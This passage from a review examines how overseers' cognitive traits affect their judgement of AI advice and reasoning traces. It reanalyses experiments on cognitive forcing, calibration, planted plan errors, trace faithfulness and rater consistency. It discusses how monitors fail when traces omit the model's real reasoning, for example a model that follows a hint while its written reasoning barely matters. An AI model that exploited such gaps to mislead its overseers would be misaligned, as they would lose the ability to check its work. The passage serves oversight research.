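A trait can also shift people's criterion, or how readily they reject the AI's answer, with little effect on total accuracy. Suppose a trait made people 10 percentage points less likely to agree with the AI on every application. Their accuracy would rise by 10 points on the three applications where the AI was wrong and fall by 10 points on the five where it was right. Overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points, which this study could easily have missed. Cau and Spano measured agreement with the AI, but their main tests of need for cognition covered only accuracy, difficulty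 and the importance rankings.

The earlier studies that Cau and Spano review had mixed results. In a 2019 study of music recommendations, explanations raised confidence among people low in need for cognition and lowered it among people high in it, but a follow-up found no effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that need for cognition affected overreliance when people solved hard mazes with AI help. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait might matter mainly when people have to ask for an explanation or decide before seeing the advice, as in the forcing designs.

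Cau and Spano's own experiment on job applications, reported in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), counts against this idea. Participants could request explanations, which is a mild kind of forcing. High scorers relied on wrong advice just as much as low scorers and performed no better, although they were more confident.

Cau and Spano then reanalysed data from 242 people in the loan and hiring experiments and found a more complicated pattern. They compared two kinds of explanation. A local explanation stated how each fact about an applicant had affected the AI's prediction, while a model-centric one described the AI's general rules. In cases where the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, participants copied it at the following rates:

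| | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% |

Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers may have engaged with the local explanation and found reasons to believe the wrong answer. If so, the trait could be a drawback for an overseer reading a fluent but mistaken reasoning trace, because each step they think through could help persuade them. The high rate of copying among high scorers in the meal experiment is consistent with this, but carelessness among the low scorers could also explain it.

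However, the reversal is based on only 133 decisions, with a p-value of .041 and an interaction odds ratio of 5.2 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 25). Cau and Spano predicted only that need for cognition would change the effect of the explanation, so the opposite pattern would have confirmed their hypothesis equally well. The rates also seem to depend heavily on the task. The published coefficients, which use the hiring task as their baseline, imply that local explanations reduced copying from 81% to 62% among low scorers and raised it from 67% to 80% among high scorers. The finding remains tentative without a new experiment that specifies the direction in advance.

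### Confidence and open-mindedness

A good overseer also needs to know when they might be wrong. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, ran two experiments on whether need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking affect how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Participants predicted people's incomes and stated how sure they were. The researchers measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, a standard formula that groups answers by confidence:

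calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For example, suppose someone is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right, and is 60% sure of each of another ten and gets six right. Their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. Lower values mean better calibration.

In the first experiment, 128 people made 20 predictions without AI help and received feedback on their answers and confidence. Neither trait was related to accuracy or calibration error. About 91% of participants were overconfident by more than five percentage points, and only one person was underconfident by that much. With so few predictions, a perfectly calibrated person who is right 70% of the time would by chance appear overconfident or underconfident by more than five points on about half of such tests. This noise would make a modest relationship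 with either trait hard to detect.

The second experiment had 159 participants. After a similar practice phase with feedback, they made 20 more predictions in one of three conditions:

- no AI help
- advice that appeared only after they had made their own prediction
- personalised help that depended on their accuracy and confidence in the practice phase

Both kinds of help raised accuracy, but calibration improved only among people who first made their own prediction. Cau and Spano attribute the improvements to participants adopting the AI's answers and confidence, not to better scrutiny of its advice. Making people decide first, which is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, therefore does not guarantee that they will examine the advice critically.

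People high in need for cognition believed they had been more accurate, but they weren't. Need for closure is negatively correlated with need for cognition, but it also tends to go with greater confidence, so high confidence alone would be a poor clue to which trait someone has.

Participants high in actively open-minded thinking were more accurate. They agreed with the AI more often and were less likely to reject correct advice. They may have been better at recognising good advice, or just more willing to follow an AI that was usually helpful. In the second case, the advantage could disappear with a less reliable AI. About a third of participants had no AI help, so part of the higher accuracy may have been unrelated to advice.

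Other research that Cau and Spano describe also favours actively open-minded thinking over need for cognition:

- Haran and colleagues (2013) found that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking gathered more information in an estimation task, were more accurate and were less overconfident. The task did not involve AI.
- Swaroop and colleagues (2025) identified people who tended to over-rely on AI by giving them a few test questions. These people scored lower on actively open-minded thinking than others, but about the same on need for cognition.
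- Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. These explanations improved participants' later decisions without the AI, especially among those high in actively open-minded thinking, but did not stop overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment and all of Cau and Spano's analyses divided people into "high" and "low" scorers at the median. This treats someone just above the median the same as the highest scorer, and typically shrinks a correlation by about 20%. The study in the earlier example, which needed about 215 people to detect an observed correlation of .19, would need about 340 with a median split. A null result from these studies is therefore weaker evidence against an effect than the number of participants suggests.

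### Reviewing AI plans with planted errors

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) avoided this loss of information by keeping the trait scores continuous. Their task was also closer to an overseer's work, because participants reviewed the AI's plan, a short list of proposed steps, as well as its final text. To judge the plan, participants had to decide whether the AI had approached the problem in the right way.

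Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people in the UK and the US for an online experiment with five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that the researchers had produced beforehand with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft:

- The plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step.
- The plan for reorganising council minutes lacked an essential step.
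- The plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps.

The other two plans, for a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors.

Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions about the plan, rated it again and wrote feedback. The questions, a form of cognitive forcing, varied by group. One group chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed in taking it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it did not claim an error when none had been planted.

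Several of the 12 people in separate interviews had at first focused on the draft and paid little attention to the plan. The questions led them to examine steps they had skipped. When asked about assumptions, one participant realised that the AI had relied on information missing from the source material.

Before the tasks, participants completed questionnaires on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking. Ghosh and colleagues had no hypotheses about either trait, but controlled for both when they compared the groups, along with familiarity with AI, use of it and trust in it.

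People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less likely to revise their rating. The odds of a revision fell by 40% with each additional unit on the scale (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.77). For example, if one person had a 30% chance of changing their rating, someone who scored one unit higher would have about a 20% chance. Need for cognition had no significant effect.

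People who value changing their minds did so less, which seems odd. They may have considered the evidence carefully the first time and had less to correct, or they may have endorsed open-mindedness on the questionnaire without practising it. The rating changes cannot show which explanation is right, because Ghosh and colleagues counted any change, for better or worse. Accuracy would help distinguish them, but the published accuracy results contradict each other.

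### Which way the accuracy result points

In the published model, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking gave less accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.72, p < .001). But the model also reverses the results for the four groups. The group that considered assumptions was the most accurate in the raw data but has the lowest figure after statistical adjustment, while the what-if group moves from lowest to highest. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones.

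A likely explanation is that the model predicts errors instead of correct answers. Subtracting each adjusted figure from 100% restores the raw order exactly.

| Group | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted "accuracy" as published | Accuracy if the figure is an error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Neither exercise | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

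The results for the tasks also reverse. Raw accuracy was lower on the three tasks with planted errors, but the model's estimated chance of a correct answer is higher for those tasks. In one passage, Ghosh and colleagues also interpret the assumptions group's low adjusted figure as a reduced chance of making a mistake, which is how one would read it if it were an error rate.

Adjusting for differences between the groups is very unlikely to have caused the reversal. Every participant did all five tasks, and the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation. Need for cognition differed slightly between the groups (p = .05), but its estimated effect is far too small to explain the reversal. The assumptions and what-if groups would have had to differ by about eight points in average need for cognition, on a 1-to-5 scale, for the adjustment to reverse their order.

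But a coding error would not explain why the adjusted gap in accuracy between the assumptions and what-if groups is 25 percentage points, when the published statistics imply a raw gap of at most about 12. Confirming what happened would require the original data.

If the model does predict errors, both trait results change direction. The odds ratio for an accurate answer becomes the inverse of the published one:

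| Trait | Odds ratio as published | Odds ratio if the outcome is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.86) | 1.39 (1.16 to 1.67) |
| Need for cognition | 1.21 (0.98 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.68 to 1.02) |

As published, the results suggest that people high in actively open-minded thinking were less accurate and more stubborn. If the coding is wrong, the corrected results would show that they were more accurate and changed their ratings less, which would suggest a careful first judgement and agree with Cau and Spano's second income experiment. Organisations should not use the accuracy result as evidence for or against choosing open-minded overseers until someone has checked the coding. The possible coding error does not seem to affect the result on revising ratings, which comes from a separate model where the groups fall in the same order before and after adjustment.

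Need for cognition would change from a possible advantage to a possible disadvantage, although neither version is statistically significant (p = .07). A disadvantage would fit the suggestion that wrong explanations more easily persuade people who enjoy thinking. But the results of the meal and loan experiments were also ambiguous, so a third uncertain result adds little.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the exercises worked differently for people with different traits and experience of AI. The coding does not affect this test, because reversing an outcome leaves its p-value unchanged. The differences were not significant for accuracy (p = .27) or for revising ratings (p = .08). These results do not support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that forcing helps some people more than others, though a study of this size could easily miss such a difference.

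Even if the coding were settled, the results would not show whether open-minded people are better at telling sound plans from flawed ones or just quicker to criticise. Ghosh and colleagues report overreliance and underreliance for each group, but not by trait. Because three of the five plans were flawed, someone who claimed to have found the right error every time could score 60% without being able to recognise a sound plan. A follow-up would need more plans per person, with separate results for sound and flawed ones. It would also need unfamiliar steps, since these participants reviewed ordinary procedures for ordinary writing tasks.

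### The experiments compared

The table also includes two experiments from earlier sections, by Lau and colleagues and by Yang and Li. None of the experiments measured need for closure or tolerance of ambiguity as a trait, though Yang and Li tried to induce need for closure.

| Study | Sample | Trait and its role | Outcome | Effect | Need for closure or tolerance of ambiguity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
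| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 199 | Need for cognition, compared in subgroups | Copying wrong advice | Forcing reduced copying by 20 points in high scorers and 13 in low scorers; difference not tested | No |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 288 | Need for cognition, tested | Accuracy | No significant effect (p = .78) | No |
| Cau and Spano, loans and hiring reanalysed | 242 (133 decisions in the key test) | Need for cognition, tested | Copying wrong, low-confidence advice | Local explanations reduced copying in low scorers and increased it in high scorers (p = .041) | No |
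| Cau and Spano, incomes without AI | 128 | Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, tested | Accuracy and calibration | No significant effects | No |
| Cau and Spano, incomes with and without AI | 159 | Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, tested | Accuracy | Higher with actively open-minded thinking; no gain with need for cognition | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues, revising ratings | 214 | Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, controls | Any change of rating | Less change with actively open-minded thinking (odds ratio 0.60) | No |
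| Ghosh and colleagues, finding errors | 214 | Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, controls | Accuracy of feedback | Actively open-minded thinking: odds ratio 0.72 as published, 1.39 if the outcome is an error | No |
| Lau and colleagues, chatbot statements | 191 | Critical thinking in AI use, tested | Accuracy | 6.9 points higher per scale point | No |
| Yang and Li, share prices | 145 | Need for closure, induced | Following advice | More following of the poor adviser on one of two measures | No, only induced |

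## Experiments on how people read AI reasoning

In most of the advice experiments, participants saw an answer with a short explanation. Other researchers have shown people the reasoning traces. None of the experiments below measured need for closure, tolerance of ambiguity or any other cognitive style, so they can't show which kinds of people read traces well. But they indicate how much a reader could learn from a trace, which limits how much any trait could matter.

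Overseers may want to know whether the argument in a trace is sound, which a competent reader can often check from the text. They may also want to know whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace can be legible, or easy to follow, without being faithful.

### Finding the steps that influenced later ones

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in an AI's reasoning influenced a later one. To find the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate the later one again. The model always chose its most likely next word, so any change had to come from the deletion. A second AI model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted the deleted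 sentence as an influence if the rating was 2 or less and as no influence if it was 8 or more, and they excluded cases in between.

The participants were 80 native English speakers with university degrees. They answered 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy school mathematics problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influential one.

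In one item, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, because without it the model began a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". B looks right because it is the only option that contains the distance, but the model could still take the distance from the original problem if B was missing.

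Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only about 40% of the time. In one of these questions, the model works out the price of some glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The most popular choice was a calculation, but the sentence depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." A monitor could easily mistake such a sentence for a sign that the model had detected a problem in its arithmetic.

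The test is strict because a deletion counts as an influence if it changes the next sentence, even when the argument and final answer stay the same. Someone could fail every question and still notice a wrong calculation. The results are therefore evidence of how well people can infer a model's process from its text, but little evidence of how well they can check its logic.

### How much the readers differed

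Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. If everyone had the same 29% chance of answering each of the 50 questions correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The remaining variation implies real differences between people, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Levy and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a uniform failure and suggest that even exceptional ability would give no advantage.

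These differences seem to come entirely from one model's traces:

| Traces written by | Average accuracy | Standard deviation observed | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 16.6 points | about 10 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9% | 7.3 points | about 8 points |

People differed reliably only on the traces where the group did better than chance. Some may have understood DeepSeek-R1's traces better, or they may have used a simple strategy that happened to work more often for that model, such as choosing the option closest in topic to the target.

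Scientific background, level of education, experience with AI, confidence and time spent on a question did not predict accuracy. With only 80 people and noisy scores, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. If cognitive style has a true correlation of .30 with this skill, a study of the same size using the 15-item need for closure scale would detect it less than 40% of the time.

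### Useful traces that people dislike reading

Readers' difficulty with a trace is also a poor guide to its value. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), the researchers trained four small language models on questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of reasoning text:

- the original traces from DeepSeek-R1
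- short summaries of those traces by another model
- explanations that the other model wrote afterwards
- correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts

The original traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's correct traces were among the least useful for training. The researchers then showed each kind of text to a separate group of 25 people, who rated five examples on five-point scales.

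| Average rating | Original trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Participants found the original traces hardest to follow and by far the most frustrating. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might react especially badly to them, but Bhambri and colleagues did not measure this. They also collected only ratings, so it is unknown whether frustrated participants would have been worse at spotting a mistake. The training result comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

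A trace can help a model even when it isn't a valid argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of school mathematics problems of the kind they had trained on, though they never wrote a valid trace. An overseer who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would have rejected all these correct answers. But a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

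### What AI judges can recover from the text

Perhaps human readers just aren't skilled enough, and the information is in the text for a better reader to find. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this with AI judges instead of people. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance that the model would reach its final answer:

importance = P(final answer, continuing after the step) − P(final answer, continuing from just before it)

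They estimated these chances by having the model continue about 50 times from each point. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. This measure is closer to what an overseer wants to know than whether the next sentence changes, but a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway.

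Reasoning steps that look alike can have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and that sentence had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Fewer than 2% of steps in the main test were consequential. The best judge without special training scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given measurement noise. Training the judges on examples helped, but mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. When the stronger trained judges ranked the steps in those traces, 55–60% of the top 0.5% were consequential, which was about the most achievable given the noise. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8–16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, although 72% was achievable.

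Du and colleagues point out that the better result for wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the decisive step was often the sentence announcing the answer, which is easy to find. The judges were also open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might recover more. But the largest trained judges did little better than the smallest, which suggests that much of the information isn't in the text.

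Some traces contain no consequential steps. When the researchers asked a model to judge moral dilemmas, 58% of its traces had at least one such step, but only 15% did when the researchers added a hint about which answer an expert favoured. The model usually followed the hint, and the reasoning it then wrote mostly made no difference to the answer.

A model's internal activity may hold information that its text lacks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to separate correct traces from wrong ones, using one simple classifier trained on this activity and another trained on surface features of the text. Given one correct trace and one wrong one, the first classifier would tell which was correct 95% of the time and the second 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond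 to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 and 0.3. The models' stated confidence was also nearly the same for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87), so a reader who relied on it would learn little. A person who checks the mathematics could do better than the text classifier, which used only surface features.

### The limit on any reader

Bayes' rule explains why reading skill can't make up for missing information. For an overseer trying to work out whether a model misbehaved:

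odds after reading = odds before reading × P(this text if it misbehaved) / P(this text if it behaved well)

If the text is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and reading it should change nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs but writes the same kinds of trace in those runs as in the rest. A lenient monitor who flags 5% of traces will catch 5% of the bad runs and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, while a strict monitor who flags 60% will catch 60% and wrongly flag 60%. Their criteria differ greatly, but both have a d′ of zero.

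When a trace leaves out part of the model's reasoning, overseers' cognitive styles can affect only how confident they are and how readily they accept the trace. Patience, open-mindedness and enjoyment of hard thinking can't supply the missing part, but they might lead someone to distrust the trace and look for other evidence, such as a record of the model's actions. This limit is becoming more important because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

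Most traces are probably somewhat informative, which leaves some room for traits to affect sensitivity. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to measure how much different texts help people judge an AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight university-entrance science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Participants judged whether the AI's answer to each problem was right and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were right. About 25 people saw each kind of text. The d′ and c columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates, and a higher c means more reluctance to flag an answer as wrong.

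| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | +0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | +0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | +0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | +0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' data, traces made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they raised discrimination (d′) about as much as the two-sided arguments did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination. The difference in criterion is clearer, with people who saw a trace more inclined to accept answers. The gain in d′ from traces could be chance, because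 its standard error is about 0.26.

Participants reacted very differently to the same kind of text. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and 67% of their judgements were correct. A trait that made traces feel more satisfying could therefore raise acceptance without improving accuracy. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

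*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied people who knew a relevant fact and had been told the AI lacked it. Showing them the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with the AI from 77% to about 81%, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive. If length had little effect, people may have been responding mainly to the presence of reasoning.

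### Errors that careful reading can catch

People are much better at spotting a flaw when it is in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one AI judgement of a moral situation shown in a picture and a short description. The researchers had planted a single type of error in some of the reasoning and left the rest unaltered. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates, with the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate.

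| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to catch a missing step they have to notice what isn't there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Missing steps were the most common fault in the reasoning of six real models, according to an AI judge whose work two people partly checked. They could be especially hard to spot in unfamiliar reasoning, where the reader doesn't know which steps to expect.

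More specific questions may help. When Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, the models caught 31% of the missing steps if asked a general question about errors and 79% if the question listed the types of error, with no more false alarms. Nobody tried the second question on the human participants.

Confident wording reduced the share of reasoning that people flagged from 47% to 41%. The researchers interpret this as weaker error detection, but these averages appear to include reasoning without flaws, since the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag any reasoning, flawed or not, without making errors harder to see.

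Readers also look for errors in different places. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants reading long traces started with the model's plan, others started with its key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. The long traces overloaded them, and several used web searches or their own knowledge to check a step. Cognitive style might influence these habits, but the closest evidence is about attitudes to AI. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people with more favourable attitudes to AI overrelied on it more, and attitudes predicted error detection better than demographics did.

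### Strange moves and inhuman mistakes

Games provide many examples of AI behaviour that is strange but correct. In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 players each played eight games and guessed whether each opponent was human. Each opponent was a person, Maia, which is a program that imitates human play, or the chess engine Stockfish, at either a low setting or full strength.

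Players identified full-strength Stockfish as a machine in 75% of its games, yet rated it the strongest opponent. They used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often about the weakened version, which sometimes makes artificial mistakes. People could therefore recognise strong play even when it seemed inhuman. But they had evidence of the full-strength engine's quality because they were losing to it, and a reader of an unfamiliar reasoning trace usually lacks such evidence.

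Players also interpreted similar mistakes differently. Some took a blunder as a sign of a human opponent, while others took it as a sign of a computer pretending to be weak. Eisma and colleagues measured chess ratings but not cognitive style. Higher-rated players tended to rate full-strength Stockfish as stronger, but the correlation (.35) was not significant in this small sample.

People can admire surprising moves. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) modelled which moves users of the chess site Lichess consider brilliant. The model predicted that moves rated highly by both a weak and a strong engine would seem less brilliant, which suggests that people value good moves that are hard to find. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that 241 people playing the cooperative card game Hanabi gave some of their highest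 teamwork ratings to AI partners that had learned to play, rather than to those following hand-written rules. The paper contrasts this with a 2021 study in which people preferred rule-based partners. The partners preferred in the 2025 study also scored among the best on objective measures, so their skill may have outweighed any strangeness in their play.

The clearest evidence that strangeness itself lowers ratings comes from a study of wrong answers. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. They paired mistakes that other parents had rated equally useless, but only one in each pair was a mistake a reasonable person might make. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, giving advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than giving advice on baby food.

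The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the more understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the others. The chatbot was highly accurate overall. An absurd mistake may be a sign of incompetence in a person, but not necessarily in an AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to people's habit of judging AI by human standards, and tested a way to reduce it. Participants repeatedly assigned easy and hard mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. The AI did better than the human on hard problems and worse on easy ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as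 a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

To see whether a similar change would help overseers, researchers could use the test suggested earlier, in which they rewrite traces without first-person language.

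## Differences between raters and judges in oversight studies

Overseers who read the same material often reach different verdicts. Cognitive style can explain this only if the same people are stricter than others over time and across different material. Studies of raters, and of people judging AI in oversight experiments, give some idea of how long such differences last and what predicts them. Few of these studies involve reasoning traces, since much of the rating data concerns harmful or offensive language and the judges in the oversight experiments mostly saw an AI's arguments for an answer.

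### How far raters agree with themselves

Raters often contradict their own earlier answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, or raters, cites a 2025 study in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. It also cites evidence that fatigue and item order shift people's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, one person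 rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each type of harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within one type of harm / variance expected in random sets of their scores

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar scores to requests involving the same type of harm. The ratios varied continuously, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable raters.

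Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They simulated panels of five raters because developers often have only a few ratings per item. In their more detailed results, the verdict flipped on 17 requests when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts were therefore close enough to flip whichever half the panel came from.

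The more consistent half also gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Requests about the same type of harm can differ in severity, and a rater who gives 20 to a mild one and 90 to a serious one will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives both 90. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove raters who distinguish well between cases. The measure could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Having people rate identical items twice avoids this problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend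 at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

### What predicts a rater's verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable, predictable trait. In their model of 97 PluriHarms raters, demographics, politics and three psychological scores all failed to significantly predict the inconsistency ratio. The results identify those three scores only by number. The published figures imply that about 11% of the remaining variation lay between raters, 51% between types of harm, and 37% in neither. So people did differ somewhat across types of harm, but the measured traits did not explain why. With 97 raters, the study could have missed a modest effect.

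Personality seems to have more to do with how severe raters are. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study linking agreeableness and conscientiousness, two of the Big Five personality traits, to more lenient ratings. They also cite a 2024 study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Leniency resembles a difference in criterion, but these studies cannot measure sensitivity because offensiveness usually has no agreed right answer.

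Need for closure and conscientiousness correlated at .33 in Roets and Van Hiel's data, which makes it harder to predict how raters high in need for closure would judge. Discomfort with uncertainty might lead them to reject more, while conscientiousness might make them more lenient. A study would need to measure both traits to separate their effects.

Other analyses find little effect of who the rater is. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language containing more than 205,000 ratings. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect of its own, though some changed how people reacted to particular wording. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Raters' attitudes also played a strong role across the four datasets.

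An earlier analysis of one of these datasets found effects of raters' backgrounds. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these effects may have disappeared in their analysis because their model gives each rater a personal baseline. Without such baselines, a few very strict older raters who each score hundreds of comments can make older people in general look strict. The same problem can arise in studies of cognitive style when thousands of judgements come from a few dozen people. However, Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have hidden modest ones.

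### Agreeing on an answer but not on the reason

Overseers often have to say what went wrong as well as whether something did. Agreement between raters is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of eleven languages read 179 AI solutions to mathematics problems. They agreed almost perfectly with an AI judge about whether the final answer was right (κ = .93). For the wrong answers, they also decided whether the model had identified a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. They matched the AI judge on this question 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (κ = .09).

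A second group of native speakers judged the same wrong answers and largely agreed with the first group about reasons, with a kappa of .66 on the 121 cases where both groups gave a clear verdict. Beesetty then gave the AI judge the human instructions word for word, and the judge's agreement with the second group rose from .15 to .64 on the cases where all gave a clear verdict. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in the instructions, though it could easily have been mistaken for a difference in how people and machines think.

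The two groups differed in how often they left a question open. The first group never used the "not sure" option in 179 judgements, while the second marked 21 of 142 cases as unclear. Need for closure should affect this choice. But each group had only one reviewer per language, and the materials differed slightly between rounds, so the gap cannot be attributed to differences between the reviewers. Studies that force a yes-or-no verdict would miss such gaps.

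People sometimes agree far less about reasoning. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) asked people to rate how well an AI's reasoning was grounded in the evidence. Ten raters judged 30 items in Korean, and three judged 200 in English. Agreement was close to chance in both groups, with a multi-rater kappa of at most .018. The two people who rated in both languages shifted their ratings by 0.8 to 1.4 points between languages. The subject matter also changed with the language, so these shifts don't cleanly test whether people give the same item the same rating twice.

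Beesetty's reviewers had a short definition, a worked example and a yes-or-no question, which probably helped them agree. Before attributing disagreement to cognitive style, researchers would need to show that it remains when everyone understands the question the same way.

### A rationality test and ten raters

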